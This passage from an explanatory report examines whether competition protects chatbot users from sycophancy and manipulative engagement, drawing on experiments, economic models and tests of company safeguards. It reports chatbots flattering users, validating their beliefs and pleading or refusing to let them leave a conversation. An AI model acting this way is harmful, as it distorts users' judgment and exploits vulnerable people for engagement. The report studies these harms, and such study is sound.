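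The researchers then tested the common tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep talking. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

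| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the real apps | Average time spent after the reply | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something to come ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Surprise ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
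| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report increases in engagement of up to 14 times, but the largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or less than a minute and a half. The hint worked by making people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

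The findings on intention to leave give some support to the product-defect view. Neediness and restraint made people more inclined to leave, so a company that relies on them may eventually lose customers. But the most effective tactic, the hint, did not have this effect. A company that measured both outcomes could drop the pleading, keep the hint and hold users longer without a visible downside.

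The real apps had apparently not been tuned this way, since more than half of their manipulative replies used pressure, neediness or restraint. Perhaps their makers had not measured the damage. The damage may also be small, because people who say they would abandon an imaginary app may not cancel a real one.

### What no experiment has measured

None of these studies observed paying customers switching chatbots. Participants compared free versions that held none of their past conversations. Real users weigh flattery against price, quality and the trouble of starting again elsewhere, so a clear preference in ratings may be too weak to change which chatbot they pay for.

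A better test would randomly assign real subscribers to more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot for several months, and record both cancellations and the effects on their lives. AI companies already run A/B tests on their users, so they could do this easily. Outside researchers would need their cooperation.

The laboratory evidence also has gaps. None of these studies compared how much people like an ordinary chatbot and an extra-flattering one when discussing a personal quarrel, where flattery seems most tempting. The participants were mostly American adults, so the results provide little evidence about teenagers. Although Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings would change people's preferences, none of these experiments asked people to choose again after learning how flattery had affected their judgment.

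## Why competition can leave users underprotected

Competition pushes companies to serve customers better only if customers can tell what serves them. Economists have described several ways satisfied customers can still end up worse off, and three may apply to chatbots. People may overlook harm that comes later, they may use a product only because others do, or the harm may be so rare that hardly anyone hears of a case.

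### Costs to a later self

An internality is a harm that a person's choice does to them later and that they ignore or underestimate when choosing, as with smoking. For digital products, the best measurements come from social media. In 2020, for *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on web browsers and five apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, so cutting use now made it easier to use the apps less later.

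The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits. The limits took effect the next day and usually could not be overridden on the spot. Although participants got no reward for using the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with how much time they spent would have no reason to pay for it. Allcott and colleagues put the results into an economic model and attributed 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems.

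Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Overuse also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

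The participants predicted their own future use fairly well, underestimating it by only about 4%. They were much worse at allowing for habit. Some learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down, which gave them a reason to start early and weaken the habit. Their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for habit.

Flattery is probably harder to notice than lost time. A phone can count minutes, but no device alerts users when they have become too sure of themselves in a quarrel. Volunteers could not tell flattering answers from objective ones, a finding that Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) singles out as critical. However, nobody has put a price on the harm from flattery the way Allcott and colleagues did for overuse, and that harm may be small for many users.

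### A small model of flattery

A simple model shows how an internality can survive competition. Let *s* be the amount of flattery in a chatbot's replies. Its immediate appeal is *a·s − s²/2*, so a little flattery pleases and too much grates. It also does later harm of *h·s*, of which users foresee only a share, *θ*. When they choose a chatbot, they therefore act as if its flattery were worth

*a·s − s²/2 − θ·h·s*.

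This is highest at *s = a − θh*, so a company that gives users what they want will pick that level. Users would be best off at *s = a − h*, which counts all of the harm. If *a* = 1, *h* = 0.6 and *θ* = 0.25, the company picks 0.85, while the best level for users is 0.4.

| Flattery (*s*) | What users expect to gain | What they actually gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

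With these invented numbers, users choose a chatbot that leaves them slightly worse off than one with no flattery. A rival that offered 0.4 would be better for them but would lose their business, because 0.26 looks worse to them than 0.36. Adding competitors does not help, because they all face the same demand.

Demand peaks at 0.85, so the model does not predict ever more flattery. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that today's chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point". Their suggestion is reassuring about where the market is heading, but the level of flattery users like best can still be higher than is good for them.

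How much users lose depends on *h*, which nobody has measured. If *h* were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the company would pick 0.975 and the ideal would be 0.9, so users would lose almost nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot improved people's choices on tasks with a correct answer. For some kinds of advice, then, the harm from flattery may well be small compared with the value of the information.

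There is more reason to worry about conversations on personal matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be disempowering its users, for example by validating a belief that others are persecuting them or by writing a personal message that they seem to send word for word. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed potential for severe disempowerment, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. An internality would produce this pattern, because people rate a conversation before they know its consequences, but the pattern does not prove that the users came to harm.

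### Staying longer than intended

Even a company that wants only to please its users can harm them by misreading their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may wish someone would take the bowl away.

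In their model, each user has a thoughtful self, which knows what it wants from a visit, and an impulsive self, which sometimes grabs the next item. Each item is worth *v* on average while the thoughtful self is still interested, and the time it takes could have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self takes another one with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The expected benefit of a visit is

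*(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*,

and its expected length is

*1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. With no moreishness, the average visit lasts 10 items and gives a benefit of 10. If *p* rises to 0.8, the average visit lasts 14 items but the benefit falls to 6. At a *p* of about 0.91, it lasts 20 items and the benefit is zero. If *p* rises any further, the thoughtful self sees that visits are no longer worthwhile and the user quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the design with the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

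The company could also have reached visits of 20 items by making the product interesting for longer. With *q* at 0.95 and no moreishness, visits last 20 items and the benefit is 20. The company cannot tell this better product from the worthless one by the length of visits alone.

The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied fit this model well, because they prolong, though only briefly, a conversation that the user has already decided to end. In the model, the user's thoughtful self foresees the time a visit will waste and stays away if it isn't worth it, so a rival chatbot that is easier to leave could attract that user. Flattery fits less well, because a user who does not notice the harm cannot foresee it and stay away. Competition may therefore protect people better from chatbots that plead with them to stay than from chatbots that flatter them.

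To help separate the two kinds of engagement, Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose a feature in advance. Users who would sign up for a chatbot that remembers their projects might refuse one that begs them to stay. This test is less useful for flattery, because people who mistake flattery for fairness may also choose it in advance.

### What more competitors would change

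More competition can protect users, because someone with good alternatives loses little by refusing a bad product, but it can also make matters worse. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models platforms that can make their services less worthwhile to join but harder to put down. In the model, if attention is scarce, extra competitors make platforms more addictive, because each tries to take users' time from the others. The paper also finds that charging a price can reduce the problem. This may help with subscription chatbots, since a subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount however long each conversation lasts. It helps less if the company treats frequent use as a sign that the customer will renew.

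Researchers have begun to model competition between AI systems, and the most hopeful result is in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). The paper models a user who consults several AI providers, each with its own aims. Competition between them can serve the user nearly as well as a perfectly loyal adviser would, even if no provider shares the user's aims exactly, as long as some mixture of their aims comes close. The providers' biases then offset one another.

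This condition may fail if chatbots flatter their users. If one chatbot favours shares and another favours bonds, an investor who asks both can learn from their disagreement. But the 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their study, which tended to favour whatever the user already preferred. A second chatbot would therefore often confirm the first one's advice. A candid provider could supply the missing viewpoint if people asked it.

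The other results also depend on what users can find out. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), competition improves users' welfare, partly because information flows freely and companies compete to make correct predictions. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) studies platforms that learn from their users' data and finds that competition has an ambiguous effect on users' wellbeing. Users can often discover that a forecast was wrong, but it is much harder for them to discover that a chatbot should have taken their sister's side in an argument.

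### Products that people use but wish did not exist

In a collective trap, each party takes part because others do, although all would prefer that nobody did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap in social media among more than 1,000 American college students. According to their *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a price at random and make a real offer at that price to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

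TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to give up the app individually, and Instagram users wanted $47. Economists would normally take such figures as evidence that the apps benefit people, but the average TikTok user would also have paid $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have the app switched off for all participating students at the university. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. Among students who did not use the apps, 83% would have paid something to switch off TikTok and 56% to switch off Instagram.

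These averages give a rough dollar estimate of how much being left out hurts users. Compared with carrying on as usual, the average TikTok user would be $55 worse off quitting alone and $24 better off if everyone quit. Being without TikTok is $79 worse when other students have it than when they don't. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Among users who wished the app did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

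The size of the trap is uncertain. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who put a negative value on it. College students may also care more than older people about what their friends are posting. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

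For comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about a maps app, which people use without their friends, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it. Chatbots resemble maps more than Instagram in this respect, because someone who stops confiding in a chatbot doesn't miss out on social events. People may feel some pressure to use AI at work or school for fear of falling behind, but that is pressure to use a productive tool and has little to do with flattery. Friends might also become less willing to listen to one another's troubles if they all confided in chatbots, which would make quitting lonelier, though there is no good evidence of this yet. The collective trap among users is therefore a weak explanation for engagement-driven harm.

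### A trap between companies

Competition may push companies to offer flattering chatbots even though they would all earn more if none did. Suppose two companies share a market equally and each earns 50 if both offer candid chatbots. Flattery costs a company 5 in lawsuits and bad publicity, but if only one company flatters, it takes business worth 10 from the other.

| | Rival is candid | Rival flatters |
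|---|---|---|
| **Company is candid** | earns 50 | earns 40 |
| **Company flatters** | earns 55 | earns 45 |

A company earns 5 more by flattering users, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore flatter and earn 45 each, although each would earn 50 if neither did. They could avoid this outcome if a law stopped both from flattering, or if the cost of flattery rose above 10, for instance because courts awarded larger damages.

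Scholars have had a similar argument about dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. According to *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), some blame a lack of competition, because users of dominant platforms have no better alternative. Others blame fierce competition, because companies that refuse to exploit customers' weaknesses lose out to those that do. Both problems could arise with chatbots, because new users have several companies to choose from, but someone with a year of conversations stored in one chatbot may find it hard to leave.

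The trap between companies depends on how many customers a candid company would lose, and there is little evidence on this. In the example, a company that lost business worth less than 5 would do better by being candid, so there would be no trap. The preference experiments suggest that a company gains little by adding flattery but may lose goodwill by cutting it, though nobody knows how many customers would leave. The best sign of a trap is that Nick Turley warned ChatGPT staff about competitive pressure and the poor reception of the safer version.

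### Harms too rare to notice

Averages can hide rare but serious harms, and individual users are also unlikely to see them. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. If it has 1.2 billion users, that is 12,000 cases a year. But someone who knows 100 users has only about a 0.1% chance of knowing a person harmed that year, and would need to know about 69,000 users to have an even chance. Judging from their own experience, almost everyone would think the product is safe.

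Such a risk would matter to users who knew about it. If the harm were death, and users valued avoiding a death at $10 million, each user would lose the equivalent of $100 a year on average. That is large compared with the $240 a year that ChatGPT Plus costs.

A company's ordinary tests could miss the harm too. If a million people used a new version for a month in an A/B test, there would be fewer than one case on average at the assumed rate. The test could easily detect a small rise in daily use, but it would be unlikely to reveal even a doubling of the risk. To find rare harms, a company has to search its chatbot's conversations for them or test its models on dangerous situations.

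The real rate of harm is unknown. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the nearest available estimates. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society puts the first two figures at 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The third would also be about 1.2 million, since it is the same share as the second.

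These figures are for people who may be in trouble, and most of them may have been in trouble before they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that any very large group of users will include people in distress. The same person can be counted in more than one category. Because the signs are so rare, the detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

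The estimates do show how many people are at risk if a chatbot handles a crisis badly. If it made matters seriously worse for one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, it would harm 12,000 people. The estimates also show that a company can search millions of conversations and find patterns that no user could see.

Competition may also lead companies to serve unusual users less well. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two platforms at first offer different AI models, each suited to a different group. When a third model appears that is fairly good for everyone, both platforms adopt it, and average welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84 on the paper's scale because the minority is worse served. The fall is tiny, and the example shows only that such a fall is possible. But people prone to delusions are also a minority, and they may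 need a different chatbot from the one most people prefer.

Markets don't depend only on what customers see for themselves, which is the weak point of the argument from tail harms. A single death can become national news, and lawyers can bring similar cases together. Companies may also be able to reduce these harms without annoying other customers. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that build up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. In such cases a company has little commercial reason to leave a known danger in place. But it has less incentive to look for dangers than to fix those it knows about. A small company may also never have the money to compensate its victims.

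### Learning, reviews and candid rivals

Defenders of the market can reply that users learn. In the small model of flattery, if users came to foresee half the harm instead of a quarter, companies would cut flattery from 0.85 to 0.7, and users would gain 0.035 instead of losing 0.02. Some learning has clearly happened, since many of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied believed that ChatGPT's sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged.

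But users who know that chatbots flatter may still not notice when one flatters them. The trade news site PPC Land describes a simulation by a team led by MIT researchers in which a sycophantic chatbot could make even perfectly rational users confident of something false. Warning the users did not fully solve the problem. Neither did restricting the chatbot to true statements, presumably because it could still choose which ones to mention. Real people may behave differently from simulated users and stop using the chatbot, but it would still be unwise to rely on a warning label alone.

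Reviews help most with faults that many customers notice. People who enjoy flattery are likely to give a flattering chatbot good reviews. If a severe harm affects one user in 100,000 and victims write reviews as often as everyone else, only about ten in a million reviews will come from victims. Expert tests would be more useful, because a tester can pose as a user in crisis hundreds of times and publish how each chatbot responds.

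A rival could also sell a candid chatbot to the many people who prefer candour. In the small model, users who foresee the full harm of flattery would choose the candid product. Companies already sell tools that help people restrain themselves, such as apps that block other apps, though Allcott and colleagues note that digital self-control is one of the few areas where the market has produced them. Their results also suggest that more people want such tools than have them. Most phones and platforms include time limits, but Allcott and colleagues say that people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in menus.

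The candid rival's main difficulty is convincing people who do not think they have a problem. Volunteers tended to see disagreeable chatbots as biased, so users may think a candid one has an agenda. Companies with flattering chatbots can also advertise them as candid. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) models a related problem, in which platforms report how relevant their own material is to a user and a system picks from what they offer. If nothing checks the reports, exaggeration can eliminate the benefit of having more platforms to choose from. Independent tests of sycophancy would help a candid company prove its claim.

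### Parents and the preferences of adults

Parents can choose on behalf of children who do not foresee a harm. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. Allcott and colleagues think such controls can restrain children who cannot yet restrain themselves. Chatbots may be easier for parents to limit than phones, because a child without a companion chatbot is less likely to be left out. Parents who want to delay giving a child a smartphone often have to act together. Under the American pledge "Wait Until 8th", families promise to wait until the end of eighth grade, but the pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade and school have signed.

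Parents still need to know there is a problem, and a flattering conversation may look friendly to them. Parental controls also don't protect adults.

Protecting adults from what they like also has drawbacks. In a post on 14 October 2025, quoted by the news site HODL FM, Sam Altman wrote that restrictions meant to protect users' mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems. According to an economic essay from Bowdoin College, sycophancy has benefits as well as drawbacks. The essay quotes Claude's remark that some of it can also come across as understanding.

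The small model shows how large this loss can be. Suppose half of all users are vulnerable and suffer harm of 0.6 from each unit of flattery, while the other half suffer only 0.1, and a regulator cuts flattery from 0.85 to 0.4 for everyone. Each vulnerable user gains 0.10, but each of the others loses 0.12. The rule does more harm than good overall, even though it sets the best level for vulnerable users. If three-quarters of users were vulnerable, the total gain would exceed the total loss.

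Because some people overuse social media more than others, Allcott and colleagues similarly think that tools people can adjust may work better than uniform restrictions. They suggest that apps could start with time limits that users can change or switch off. A chatbot could likewise be candid by default and let adults ask for more encouragement. This would help people who never open the settings, without much inconvenience to those who know what they want. But the people most attached to flattery might be the most likely to turn it back on.

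## What companies changed, and whether harm fell

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed their chatbots several times to protect teenagers and people in distress. Most of these changes followed bad publicity or a lawsuit, as the product-defect view predicts. It is harder to tell whether the pressure caused the changes, and harder still whether fewer people were harmed.

### The main changes

OpenAI adopted one of the earliest safeguards without a lawsuit. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI language model, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped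 working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. By November 2025 it was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT, so a company can abandon a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

The family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI in October 2024. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures the same day to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters. A year later, after several lawsuits, the company imposed much broader restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban began on 25 November.

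OpenAI made changes in smaller steps. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his life, sued the company. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September and an update in October that made its default model better at recognising distress. In January 2026, it said it would predict users' ages and automatically give children a restricted version.

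The "safety summaries" followed in May. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short notes about earlier warning signs, written by a separate model. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a later conversation raises a serious concern. A request that looks harmless by itself may look different if the user talked about suicide the day before.

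On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that switches on for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The year before, Altman had called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

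### Whether outside pressure caused them

OpenAI faced so many complaints from 2025 onwards that almost anything it did would have come soon after one. A death may prompt both a lawsuit and a new safeguard without the lawsuit causing the safeguard. New features also take time to build, so Character.AI can hardly have designed its 2024 measures on the day the Setzer family sued, though it may have known that a lawsuit was coming.

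There is better evidence that outside pressure led to the ban on open-ended chats. Character.AI said it had acted after hearing concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents. When the company filed for bankruptcy a year later, it blamed legal and regulatory pressure along with operational problems in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It did not say how much the lawsuits mattered compared with the regulators, and as a defendant it had good reason not to credit the people suing it.

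OpenAI began some of its safety work before the Raine lawsuit. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was telling colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the company's growing concern to its study with MIT, the embarrassment over sycophancy, and reports of troubling conversations. The lawsuit better explains the admission about long conversations and the parental controls, both of which came within weeks of it.

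It is less clear why OpenAI launched the teen version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to improve protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram the same month, but that order did not bind OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state lawsuits, which came two months after the launch, too late to have caused it, although Florida had sued in June.

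OpenAI also made a less visible change that may matter as much as any of these. In spring 2025 its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By November the company was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which allowed it to find harms that no user had complained about.

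### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest update had made replies in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less likely to fall short of the company's own guidelines. OpenAI estimated this reduction from real conversations. It also had clinicians and an automated system grade replies to difficult test conversations.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, old GPT-5 to new |
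|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three methods show improvement, so the model probably did get better at following OpenAI's guidelines. But the automated scores may exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the newer tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Almost any other model would look better on questions chosen because the existing models answered them poorly.

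The figures for real use avoid that problem, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies undesired if the rate had been 10%, and 0.35% if it had been 1%. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and each gets one reply, the first rate would mean 42,000 undesired replies a week and the second 4,200.

The former officials writing for Georgetown Law (2025) also questioned the independence of the clinicians, who belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up. Some of the clinicians had helped write the company's ideal answers.

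The evidence for the safety summaries is similar. OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. These figures also come from difficult conversations that the company designed for the purpose.

### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders disagreed about whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Its main weakness was missing harmful patterns in longer conversations. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

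The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found the opposite. Its researchers asked both models about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Harmful content appeared in 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of the older model's, according to a summary from the European child-safety programme Better Internet for Kids (2026). GPT-5 also invited further questions 99% of the time, compared with 9% for the older model.

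Both findings could be right, because a model can become better at comforting someone in distress while also giving more dangerous detail when asked. GPT-5's new approach of answering the safe part of a request, instead of refusing all of it, may have let more dangerous detail through. CCDH also ran its test before the October update.

Even identical figures may not be comparable. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* also found 53% of responses harmful, but it used a different test, running each of 60 prompts from three fictional teenagers 20 times.

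The best evidence of change over time comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers had already run a large set of prompts on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so they ran them again afterwards. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201.

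| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |
| Ended with a question | 28% | 2% |

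The small fall in replies that offered any resource amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The other falls are larger, but not all of them mean ChatGPT became more dangerous. The share of replies naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Stanford psychiatrists had praised GPT-5 for giving specific advice instead of generically suggesting a hotline.

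The loss of questions is similarly ambiguous. Questions can prolong a conversation, but some of the missing ones were checks on whether a teenager was in immediate danger. Offers to keep talking remained.

ChatGPT's friendliness hardly changed. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects, and most of the answers were functionally the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends had complained about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused explicit romantic and sexual roleplay both before and after the launch. OpenAI had therefore made little progress on its promise about emotional dependence, which was the promise most likely to reduce use.

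Several of the safeguards seldom switched on:

- Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions spread over several chats produced none.
- Adult accounts whose users said they were 13 stayed in the adult version after a week and about 1,000 prompts.
- More than a dozen new accounts produced no alert to a parent, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour.

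OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain many of the missing alerts, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute that ran the tests, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the failures continued well beyond that window. The delay also does not explain why ChatGPT named fewer hotlines in its replies. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which if anything gives it a reason to be lenient.

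Alerts did get faster. Before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived three days after, while two sent after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. But alerts help only families who link their accounts, and Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

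The test's designers acknowledge that the teen version may not have caused the before-and-after differences, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September.

Evidence on other companies comes mainly from single tests, which cannot show a trend. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other mental health conditions. In January 2026 it judged Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, unsafe for teenagers. That spring, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots with the same harmful request. Gemini complied, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation, and ChatGPT fell in between. Claude's refusals suggest that the other companies could probably make their chatbots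 refuse too.

### What would show that harm fell

Test accounts can show how a chatbot responds to a given prompt, but not how often real users write similar prompts or what happens to those users afterwards. An outsider can easily check whether an account registered to a 15-year-old can still chat on Character.AI, but it is much harder to learn whether the 15-year-old is better off, has claimed to be 19, or has moved to another app.

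To measure whether harm fell, outside researchers would need a random sample of real, anonymized conversations and a count of serious incidents among a known number of users. The total number of incidents can rise even as the rate falls if the number of users grows enough. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025 and more than 1 billion by September 2026. With that growth, a 65% fall in the rate of bad replies would reduce their number by about 56%, if nothing else changed.

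They would also need a consistent definition of harm. Companies have good reasons to improve their definitions, but they could apply the old and new ones to the same conversations for a while, so that earlier and later figures can be compared. Auditors face the same problem. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable" a year later, but it had expanded its tests and warns against reading the two ratings as a measure of change.

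Georgetown Law's list of remedies includes public incident logs, complaint statistics, and independent audits that government agencies can review. Companies could also learn more from how they release features. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually. If it chose at random which accounts got the protections first, it could compare those accounts with the ones still waiting, and so separate the effect of the protections from the effects of other changes to the model.

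### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI argues that its business model already gives it a reason to protect users. In August 2025, it wrote that people subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT helps them, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This argument has some merit, since a subscriber's extra messages increase OpenAI's computing costs but not its revenue. An advertising business, by contrast, earns more the longer people stay because it can show them more ads.

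But people who depend on a companion chatbot also have a strong reason to keep paying for it. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. The most devoted users of GPT-4o were also paying customers.

OpenAI also has many users who pay nothing. It can benefit from them as future subscribers or as an audience for ads, but only if they keep coming back. In early 2023, Nick Turley's team hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff at the time. OpenAI was tracking return visits and had set its October 2025 target for daily users before it introduced ads, so subscriptions had not removed the pressure to increase use.

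Competition even delayed OpenAI's advertising plans. In December 2025 Altman put them on hold so staff could focus on making ChatGPT better and more personal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Ward (2025) in *OpenAI Declares "Code Red"*. Ward thought the aim was to make the chatbot "stickier".

By autumn 2026 ChatGPT had ads. Common Sense Media found that personalised advertising was on by default in new teenage accounts and could draw on a user's conversations and ChatGPT's memory of them. OpenAI says in its help pages that it does not show ads to teenagers, and testers saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. However, its legal documents contain no such promise, and a teenager with an adult account can get ads.

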